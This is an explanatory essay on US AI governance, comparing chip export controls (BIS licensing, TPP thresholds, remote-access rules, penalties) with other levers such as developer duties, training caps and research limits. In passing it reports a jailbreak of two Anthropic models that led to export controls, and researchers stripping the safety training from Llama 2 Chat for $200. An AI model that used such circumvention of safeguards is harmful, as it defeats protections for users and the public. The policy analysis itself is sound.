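# Concentrating AI governance on chips or spreading it across many levers

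## The levers on AI development and how chip controls work

Advanced AI systems depend on specialised chips, the data centres and electricity that run them, money, skilled researchers, and the companies that combine these to train a model. A government that wants to slow, steer or oversee AI can act on any of these, which policy writers often call levers. Since October 2022 the United States has relied most on chips, mostly through export controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to keep concentrating on chips or divide the effort among several levers. Almost nobody proposes relying on chip controls alone or having none, so the disagreement is about where to direct additional staff, money and votes.

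BIS got a larger enforcement budget for fiscal year 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers, according to a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Suppose it receives 100 new officers. Its head could put all of them on diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a user or country that the law bars from having them. They would trace servers through resellers, visit warehouses and build cases against smugglers. Or the head could keep 40 on that work and assign the other 60 to checking shipments of chipmaking tools, finding out who rents computing power from foreign data centres, and examining AI models before foreign customers use them.

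### The levers

- Chips. This lever acts on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. The governments that host the few firms able to make the chips, or the tools and memory behind them, hold it: the United States above all, with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- Developers' legal duties. These act on the companies that train models, and legislatures and regulators hold them. A law might oblige a developer to test a model, report accidents, or ask permission before a very large training run.
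- Access to models and their weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The developer decides who gets access unless a government steps in, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 with two models from the US company Anthropic.
- Power and data centres. Large training runs need buildings with a big electricity supply. Planning bodies, grid operators and energy regulators decide whether a company may put one up and connect it.
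- Capital. Investors and lenders pay for the chips and the buildings, and finance ministries and securities regulators can forbid or screen what they fund.
- Researchers and methods. Know-how travels with people, papers and published code. Immigration offices, universities and the developers' own publication policies affect how fast it travels.

BIS can regulate the first of these directly. Export law also gives it some authority over model access, and a little over researchers, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export. The rest belong to other bodies with their own staff and statutes, so Congress would have to decide whether to fund the 100 officers there instead.

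### How a chip control works

BIS writes the rules, decides on licences and investigates breaches for AI chips and every other product with both civilian and military uses. According to Miller & Chevalier, its rule changes in the eighteen months to mid-2026 also covered laboratory flow cytometers, sporting shotguns, crop-spraying drones and trade with Syria.

BIS mostly sets performance limits rather than listing products by name, and controls any chip that exceeds them. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the National Law Review (2026) gives as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 495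 trillion of these a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 (2 × 494.75 × 16). The newer B200 scores about 36,000. The 2022 rules also looked at interconnect speed, how fast chips pass data to one another, which a designer could reduce without reducing processing power. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) explains that BIS replaced interconnect speed in October 2023 with performance density, roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip.

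A licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a given destination, user or use. Before November 2026, exporters of advanced chips needed one for about 40 countries. They also needed one to sell anywhere in the world to a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore falls under the control even where Singapore does not. BIS restated the headquarters requirement in May 2026, after it had announced a rule and then declined to enforce it, leaving exporters unsure which version applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

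BIS then considers the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application they choose. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* requires the government to resolve the case within 90 calendar days or send it to the President. The review policy depends on the item and destination. Officials start out expecting to deny the license if there is a presumption of denial, while the outcome of a case-by-case review depends on the details of the application. Each department makes its own recommendation, but the departments do not always have the same information. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says* describes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that BIS's data systems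 do not give the other departments easy access to all relevant information about the buyers.

An export licence depends on promises about where the chips will be and who will use them. Officers abroad can check these promises by visiting the buyer and asking to see the machines. BIS also relies on companies for some of the checking. For the chips it agreed in January 2026 to consider licensing for export to China, it asks that an outside laboratory test every shipment before it leaves the United States, that the recipient screen its own customers, and that the exporter provide a list of remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

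Violators face fines, criminal charges, or a loss of access to US goods. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to $140 million in penalties and forfeitures for sales to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping equipment without licences through its Korean subsidiary. Miller & Chevalier note that this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. BIS can also put a foreign organisation on its Entity List, which means anyone sending it controlled US items needs a licence. According to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, the list had about 3,400 parties in September 2025, about 1,100 of them Chinese.

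### Several controls in a row

One of those two large penalties concerned design software and hardware, and the other concerned factory equipment. Neither involved a finished AI chip, and together they give a fair picture of what "controlling chips" covers in practice.

The chip supply chain starts with chipmaking machines. Five firms dominate that market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the market's value added, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. US controls therefore work well only if the Dutch and Japanese governments keep theirs aligned. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2026 would tighten the US rules and try to get allies to match them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese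 Progress in AI Race* (2026).

The next link is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The processor is of little use without this memory, and BIS began controlling it in December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The link after that is fabrication. A Chinese company could design its own chip and pay a foundry outside China to make it, so since January 2025 foundries and packaging firms have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS has approved the designer. Finished chips, the link most people have in mind, come after fabrication.

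The last link is remote access, in which a customer rents the computing power of chips that stay in someone else's data centre. For years BIS's published advice was that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of its new position. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review report that before BIS changed its position, as controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips, and data centres there offered the computing power to Chinese customers.

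BIS added most of these links because buyers had found, or could easily find, a way around the previous one. A head of BIS who put all 100 officers on chips would therefore still have to choose between auditing toolmakers, questioning foundries, following servers through Malaysia and identifying a data centre's tenants, and these jobs require rather different skills.

### Timeline of the US controls

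- 7 October 2022. BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and chipmaking tools bound for China.
- 17 October 2023. BIS changes the performance measures, widens the licence requirement for chips to more than 40 countries, and covers more types of tool. BIS describes the aim as limiting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.
- 15 January 2025. In the last days of the Biden administration BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries and a new control on some model weights. Exporters have until 15 May to comply.
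- 13 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Trump administration's BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule and will replace it. The text stays on the books for another eighteen months.
- 13 January 2026. BIS moves from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, with conditions. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) ties the change to an announcement by President Trump the month before.
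- 19 November 2026. The remote-access rule takes effect. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives firms with headquarters in China, or in another embargoed country, more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. The same rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

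The agency responsible for a lever does not always decide how to use it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers read this statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### Three aims

People who argue about levers often have different aims. Some want to hold back a rival's AI, which in American debate nearly always means China's. Others mainly want to oversee their own country's developers. A third group wants governments to keep the option of stopping the largest training runs if these come to look too dangerous. A lever that suits one aim can be nearly useless for another. The table roughly sorts the levers by aim.

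| Lever | Denying a rival | Overseeing one's own developers | Keeping the option to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, through export licences | Only with a reporting duty at home | Yes, if governments also know where chips are at home |
| Developers' legal duties | No | Yes | Yes, within the law's reach |
| Model access and weights | Partly: finished models only | Yes | No |
| Power and data centres | Little | Partly: shows where large runs can happen | Yes, at home |
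| Capital | Partly | Little | Slows, does not stop |
| Researchers and methods | Partly | Little | Little |

Export controls were designed to deny technology to foreign buyers. They work without the buyer's consent, whereas an American law on developers does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. Even so, the realistic goal is delay. The American Action Forum argues that Cold War controls slowed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology without preventing it, and it expects the same of the chip controls.

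Export controls do almost nothing for domestic oversight because they apply when something crosses a border. An American developer that fills an American data centre with American chips needs no export licence. The November 2026 rule also doesn't cover computing power rented from a facility inside the United States, as the National Law Review points out. Even if all 100 officers worked on diversion, they would not learn what the leading American companies are training. A government could use chips for domestic oversight, for example by requiring the owners of very large clusters to register them, but it would need a different law.

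Export law once gave Washington leverage over a domestic developer through access to its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a partner company reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company responded by switching the models off for every customer. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government gained some oversight quickly,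 but only through an agreement with one company, and no statute settles what it may ask of the next one.

An order like that would not serve the third aim, because it stops people from using a finished model but leaves the developer free to train another. To halt development, a government must know where the big clusters are and be able to shut them down. The same must hold in other countries, or development will move there. Chips and data centres suit this best because they are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. But the chip policy that best serves denial may not be the one that best serves a halt. Refusing to sell gives China more reason to build its own supply, which foreign inspectors could not count without China's agreement. Selling keeps China dependent on chips whose numbers the United States knows, but makes China a stronger rival in the meantime.

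## The case for concentrating on chips

The best-known argument for concentrating on chips starts from the fact that they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power, or compute, with the other things a developer needs to make a model: data, algorithms and skilled people. It concludes that compute is the easiest of these to regulate because it is detectable, excludable (a government can withhold it from particular users) and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is so concentrated that a government can reach nearly all of the world's supply through a handful of companies.

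Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, whose models such a policy would affect. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say suspicion about this is healthy and ask readers to take little for granted. Most of the argument rests on facts about hardware that outsiders can check.

### What chips have that data, methods and people lack

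Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need so much space and electricity. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 H100s at Amazon's cloud business. Each set of eight chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers use more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs permits and a large allocation of power, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Datasets and training methods leave no such traces, since they fit on a drive and two companies can use the same method without anyone outside knowing. Skilled people are easier to track than data or methods but harder to track than chips, because employers often publish who works for them but rarely what those people are working on.

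Finding a large data centre doesn't establish that it is used for AI, since most do ordinary computing. Satellite pictures don't show which models a site is training. An owner could also hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, although the researchers knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

Withholding a chip is simple because a chip that is busy with one user's work can't do another's. Anyone who wants computing power must own chips or rent time on them, and the owner can cut off a tenant by closing the connection. Once a researcher has published a method, however, others can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Intellectual property law and contracts help a little, but they are weak across borders and may mostly hold back people who obey the law.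 Civil liberties limit control over skilled people. A government can refuse an engineer a visa or stop paying for a degree, but it can't decently forbid the engineer to think about a problem.

Chips are also easy to measure. Officials can count them, and manufacturers publish each model's speed and memory. Skill has no equivalent unit. Citation counts, the obvious candidate, vary by field and favour older scientists. Data and algorithms fall in between. Anyone can measure the size of a dataset, for example, but its size is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from it.

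The supply chain makes all of this easier. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when the paper was written. New suppliers can't appear quickly, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that can give orders to these few firms can therefore reach almost every advanced chip, including those not yet made.

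Sastry and colleagues graded each input on the four properties and added the trained model, which is the output.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

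The grades are judgements rather than measurements. Compute gets much better grades overall, but the bottom right-hand entry gives some support to the case for other levers. Only tens of organisations develop frontier models, so a government that wants to deal with few companies could also deal with developers.

### Adding up computing power

BIS has built its chip rules on this ease of measurement. The regulation's own formula for its unit, TPP, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

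TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak multiply-accumulate rate in trillions per second, and the bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets conventionally count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an official can usually multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. BIS also closed off two ways to game the figure. A chip that works at several bit lengths is assigned the highest of its scores, and the speed must be for dense arithmetic, without the boost that some chips get by skipping zeros.

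Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page for a university computing service, gives the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with that boost and half as much without it. The dense speed, 989.5 trillion, times 16 bits gives the H100's TPP of 15,832. The total for a cluster is a matter of multiplication:

- 10,000 H100s: 158,320,000, or about 158 million
- 100,000 H100s: 1,583,200,000, or about 1.58 billion

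Data-centre chips come under BIS's strictest category at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if their computing power is dense enough. An H100's TPP is 3.3 times the higher threshold and almost ten times the lower one. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the export regulations, a company applying for a licence must state the aggregate TPP of each item it wants to ship. TPP can also be used to measure data centres. November's remote-access rule starts to apply at the equivalent of about 758 H100s, so a foreign site that gave Chinese-headquartered firms the use of 10,000 would be at about 13 times the threshold.

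A regulator can also use a chip count to estimate what its owner could train. If chips reach about 30% of their peak speed in practice, as Sastry and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would need about 390 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need about 39. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if its chips were in one data centre with fast enough connections between them. Regulators can easily check an exact limit like this, but companies can also easily stay just under it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s falls about 1% short of 10^20 operations per second.

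TPP has its own flaws. "An H100" can mean a version on a plug-in card that scores only 12,104, so a report of 10,000 chips may overstate their total TPP by a quarter or more. TPP also ignores memory. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) points out that the newer H200 has the same processor as the H100 but runs finished models faster because it has more and better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), therefore limits both measures. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter may also ship to China at most half as much of the product as it ships to American customers, and BIS could not set limits like these on ideas or engineers.

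### Other measures depend on knowing who has chips

None of this shows that BIS should assign its next 100 officers to chips, because the easiest lever to pull may already have enough people working on it. Sastry and colleagues themselves write that governance of compute is "not the whole story of AI governance". The case for concentrating on chips needs a further reason, and one possible reason is that other measures work badly without information about chips.

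Proponents of focusing on chips expect rules on how people use AI, but think that regulating use alone, as most industries do through product standards and liability, can't handle the worst risks. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so a regulator can't find every copy, and someone who steals the weights won't ask for permission to use them. The harm can also occur far from where the model is used, since someone who gets a pathogen design from a model can send it anywhere. A company could even cause serious damage with a model it uses only internally. So governments also need some view of development, and proponents think tracking compute is the most feasible way to get it.

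A training compute threshold is the clearest case. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes how the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer that crosses the threshold without reporting it breaks the law, but the regulator can act only if it finds out. A register of chip owners would help the regulator concentrate on the larger ones. On the assumptions above, a company with 10,000 H100s would need about 39 days to reach 10^25 operations, while one with 1,000 would need more than a year. Sastry and colleagues sketch an international version, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a common ledger. They think evaders would struggle to make unregistered chips because advanced chips are so hard to make.

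Knowing who owns the chips wouldn't be enough, since most developers rent them. The paper therefore proposes that cloud companies check who their large customers are and report very large jobs. It also describes stronger enforcement tools. Chips could be built to connect at full speed only to a fixed number of others, which would stop buyers from assembling huge clusters, or to require a periodically renewed digital licence to keep working. Several governments or auditors might each hold part of a "start switch" for the largest training runs. These ideas matter most to people who want to keep the option of halting AI development, but they were only sketches when the paper was written, and it reserves some of them for extreme scenarios.

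How much a threshold depends on chip records varies by developer. The leading American companies are already well known, and Sastry and colleagues accept that public information usually gives a rough idea of which developers have a lot of compute. A regulator could question those companies now without a register. The records matter for developers that hide or are in countries that don't cooperate. They also require officers with the right expertise, because someone who traces smuggled servers through Malaysia learns a lot about Malaysian resellers but very little about who owns chips in Texas.

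### Specialists get better at the job

Officers and lawyers who specialize for years get better at their work, and experience helps with chip rules because they are so technical. Under the January 2025 foundry rule, for example, a foundry can rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled by attesting that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). It may estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the density its manufacturing process allows, or, in borderline cases, by running design software on the chip's layout. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The estimate counts only if the foundry itself packages the chip outside China and other embargoed countries, or a BIS-approved packaging company does.

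An officer who reviews such a claim needs to know what density is plausible for a given process and which firms the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusts. Someone new to the subject would have to take the foundry's word for much of this. BIS expected the rule to bring in 375 more licence applications a year, which would give its officers plenty of practice. Even experienced staff make mistakes with rules like these. Less than four weeks after publishing this one, BIS had to correct its table of licence requirements, because the first row covered the whole category except the most powerful chips, when it should have covered only those.

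Enforcement lawyers also build expertise by staying on one subject. A prosecutor who has taken one case about diverted servers through court knows which records resellers keep, how shell companies hide a buyer, and which arguments the defence will try. If the agency moves that person to a new subject every two years, most of this knowledge goes to waste.

The argument for specialisation is sensible, but it supports keeping each officer on one subject more than keeping the whole agency on one, since a large enough agency can have separate teams for chips and models. The argument is stronger the further a new job is from what the staff already know. The head of BIS might assign 60 of the 100 new officers to three jobs. Two of them, checking shipments of chipmaking tools and finding out who rents foreign computing power, are close to existing work. The third, examining AI models, is not, and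 BIS would have to compete with AI companies for people who can do it. Specialisation is therefore a reason against adding model examiners, but only a weak reason against the other two jobs.

### Compute as China's chokepoint

The four properties don't depend on any country being short of chips. People who want to hold back China have a separate argument, based on what China lacks. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, presented it to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) names talent, capital, energy, data and compute as the factors that will decide the competition, and grants that China is strong in many of them. It has excellent engineers, a great deal of energy, capable AI companies and a government willing to spend. A US policy aimed at any of those would push against a Chinese strength. Compute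 is the exception, and Feith calls it China's "principal chokepoint".

Feith's evidence covers both the quality and the quantity of chips. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main supplier, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that American production in 2026 will be about 6.89 million chips, counted in units of Nvidia's B300, and that Huawei's will be between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% of the American total. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of chip shortages. The 2027 forecast deserves some caution, since it relies on company roadmaps and comes from a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the controls. But the production gap for 2026 is so large that American output would still far exceed Huawei's even if the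 estimates were wrong by several times.

Feith says the American lead "will last only if U.S. and allied policy preserves it". On this view, the size of the lead is a reason to put more effort into preserving it. He thinks policy has done this poorly. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and in December approved the better H200. China had received no H200s by April 2026, though he suspects Beijing's reluctance was as much the reason as American restraint. He also criticises slow additions to the Entity List, loose controls on chipmaking tools, a weak response to smuggling, and the gap on remote access that BIS has since tried to close with the November rule.

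A sceptic could conclude from this list that the lever doesn't work. Feith replies that shortages, complaints from Beijing and big smuggling efforts are what one would expect from "a policy that is biting". This is partly right, because nobody would pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy, so smuggling does show that legal supply falls short of demand. But each smuggled chip also makes the shortage smaller, which weakens the policy's effect.

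The other common objection is that controls push China to build its own industry. Feith answers that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable US controls, and that it sought self-reliance long before 2022. This shows that China would have tried to make its own AI chips anyway, but not how much harder it tries because of the controls. Sastry and colleagues are more concerned than Feith, because they expect denying access to chips to strengthen the incentive to build a separate supply chain.

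Feith also wants a policy that goes beyond chips. He asked the committee to pass six bills, of which five concern chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing power, and one deals with distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's. He also asked Congress to examine whether BIS has the staff, technical expertise and intelligence support to do its job. In practice, someone who favours concentration would do something quite similar, putting most of the effort into chips and a little into the most serious gap that chips can't cover.

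### What supporters concede

Sastry and colleagues want controls to cover only specialised AI chips in large quantities. They estimate that such chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Wider rules would let governments look into ordinary people's computers and would burden much of the economy. But narrow controls miss small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10^23 training operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models used. Sastry and colleagues also describe researchers who used one processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, which no chip control that exempts ordinary users would have prevented.

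They also expect the controls to weaken. Each year, better algorithms and cheaper hardware let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations and less money. If developers learn to split training across many small sites, the sites will also be harder to spot. Heim and colleagues, writing a month after the longer paper, say that how much these changes weaken the controls depends on whether relative or absolute ability matters. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold. A country with a tenth of the chips can now train what only the leader could train before, but the leader can use the same improvement to train something better, as long as larger runs keep producing more capable models. So chip controls can keep a rival behind for a long time, but they are worse at stopping a particular dangerous ability from spreading, because the hardware it needs gets cheaper until many people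 have it.

Heim and colleagues concede that governing compute has risks, and they worry most about the power it creates. Officials who allocate compute control a resource that more and more of the economy depends on. Companies may try to turn that control against their competitors, and governments may use it against critics. A central record of who has which chips would attract spies, and criminals who learned to trigger a remote off switch could shut down data centres. Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned". They recommend safeguards including public comment on proposed rules, review by the courts, protection for whistleblowers and regular public reports.

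American chip controls already fall short of that list. Export law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments before it acts. Its change of policy on H200 sales, for example, took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, though BIS sometimes invites comments afterwards. Officials like this freedom because notice would give buyers time to stockpile. But if Congress gave BIS many more people and much wider powers over compute under the same exemption, the public would learn of many decisions only after BIS had made them.

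## The case for several levers

Supporters of chip controls concede that the controls will weaken as training gets cheaper, and that they do little about small models. People who want governments to use several levers start from those concessions. Some would add one or two measures to strong chip controls, while others would put most of the effort elsewhere.

### Layers of control

The simplest version of the argument is in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a short comment from the London think tank Chatham House. Published in April, while Congress was considering a bill to make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised locations, the comment gives three reasons why chips no longer work as a lasting chokepoint. Demand for AI makes smuggling so profitable that many people will break the rules. Developers increasingly improve their models through better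 algorithms and designs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built a strong model for far less than its American competitors spent. And countries gain more from AI by using it widely, often through small models that don't need the best chips.

Chatham House concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and proposes three restrictions. Governments would set compute thresholds for training. They would also control inference, meaning who may run a finished model, on what queries and at what scale. Cloud companies would verify who uses frontier systems through their data centres. An adversary would have to get around all three, which would be harder than getting around one or two.

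That is true only if evading one restriction doesn't also defeat the others. Suppose one Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, and another smuggles Nvidia servers into China. A check on cloud customers could catch the first company. The second has no cloud provider to check it, doesn't need access to an American model because it can train its own, and isn't bound by an American training threshold in China. One successful smuggling operation therefore gets past all three layers, so they add very little against companies that smuggle, though they add a lot against companies that rent.

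Two of the three layers also work through compute. Supporters of chip controls point out that regulators can't easily enforce a training threshold without records of who owns chips. A cloud check works because the provider controls the machines, so it is a chip control that covers tenants as well as buyers. It may still need a new law. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the House has passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to cloud services and settle the doubts about BIS's authority. But industry groups and foreign governments object to the bill, and Carnegie's analysts think cloud controls will depend on how well the government can define a service as an export.

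Better algorithms also undermine the threshold. If DeepSeek can make a good model with less compute, other developers can make one below any fixed limit. Control over running models is the only layer that depends on the developer keeping the weights to itself. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so this layer can't control its models.

Chatham House's plan therefore spreads effort along the chip supply chain more than across levers. This could still be worthwhile, and would support moving some of the 100 new officers from smuggling to foreign data centres. Chatham House adds that allied governments need to act together on these layers, since separate national rules would leave gaps between countries. It also warns allies that controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, and recommends that like-minded states build computing infrastructure that neither power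 controls.

### A cap on training, with limits on research

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what governments would need if they decided some years from now that AI development had become too dangerous to continue. The regime he describes has these parts:

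- States ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where hardware checks confirm that nobody is using them for banned training.
- They track chip production, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
- They restrict research that would weaken the cap.
- They let other states verify all of this.

People could continue to use existing models, as long as those models were not catastrophically dangerous.

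Barnett doesn't say where the cap should be, but he builds on a draft treaty that does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. If chips reach 30% of their peak speed, as in the earlier estimates, 10,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in about four days. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the treaty would also regulate clusters of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would need about 24 days to reach the lower limit and more than six years to reach the upper one, so owners of small unmonitored clusters couldn't easily break the ban. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposed international agreements. Four limit training, at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so even people who want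 a cap disagree by a factor of a thousand about where to put it.

The cap has to be paired with research restrictions because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, a hundred times the draft treaty's cap, developers could train it under the cap in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in less than fourteen months at the fast rate. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and the approach would fail if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Research on distributed training also weakens the cap by letting a developer split one run among many sites that are each too small to monitor. Barnett thinks governments would probably need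 some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

These limits would be much harder to check than chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state may refuse to open its classified projects to inspectors. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance with the draft treaty, but leaves open exactly which research a treaty should ban. Barnett's plan pairs chip controls, the easiest lever to verify, with research limits, one of the hardest, because chip controls would gradually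 stop working without them.

Barnett also argues that governments must stop dangerous models from being trained, because controlling their use would be far harder. He counts models that could automate AI research as dangerous too. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, but a cluster of a few can run it. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so even an honest developer couldn't prove to a rival state that it had deleted everything. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors might have to watch every small cluster capable of running it.

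The contrast between training and use may not last. Newer "reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer, so part of their ability comes from compute during use. If dangerous performance requires a huge amount of this compute, only large clusters could supply it, and Barnett's regime would already be monitoring those. If it requires little, the regime would have to cover use as well.

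Barnett's advice for today is mostly about chips. He wants governments to find existing stockpiles, enforce export controls more strictly, require new chips to report their location, limit the spread of chipmaking tools, and pay for research on monitoring. He also wants mandatory reports from AI developers and talks with China. This advice would suit a head of BIS who put most of the 100 officers on diversion. It fits less well with BIS's policy on remote access, which treats Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres as a gap to close. Barnett would rather small buyers rent chips than own them, which keeps the hardware in a few large places that inspectors can find.

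All of this depends on political will, and Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections now, though he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also grants that governments willing to accept much less certainty, for example by relying on liability law or companies' own reports, would have less use for comprehensive monitoring.

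### Regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a law that would cover companies based on how much they spend, whatever models they make. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States make frontier systems.

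Their main criticism is of the training compute threshold. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it. Around the same time OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this problem to get worse as developers rely less on the size of the initial training run.

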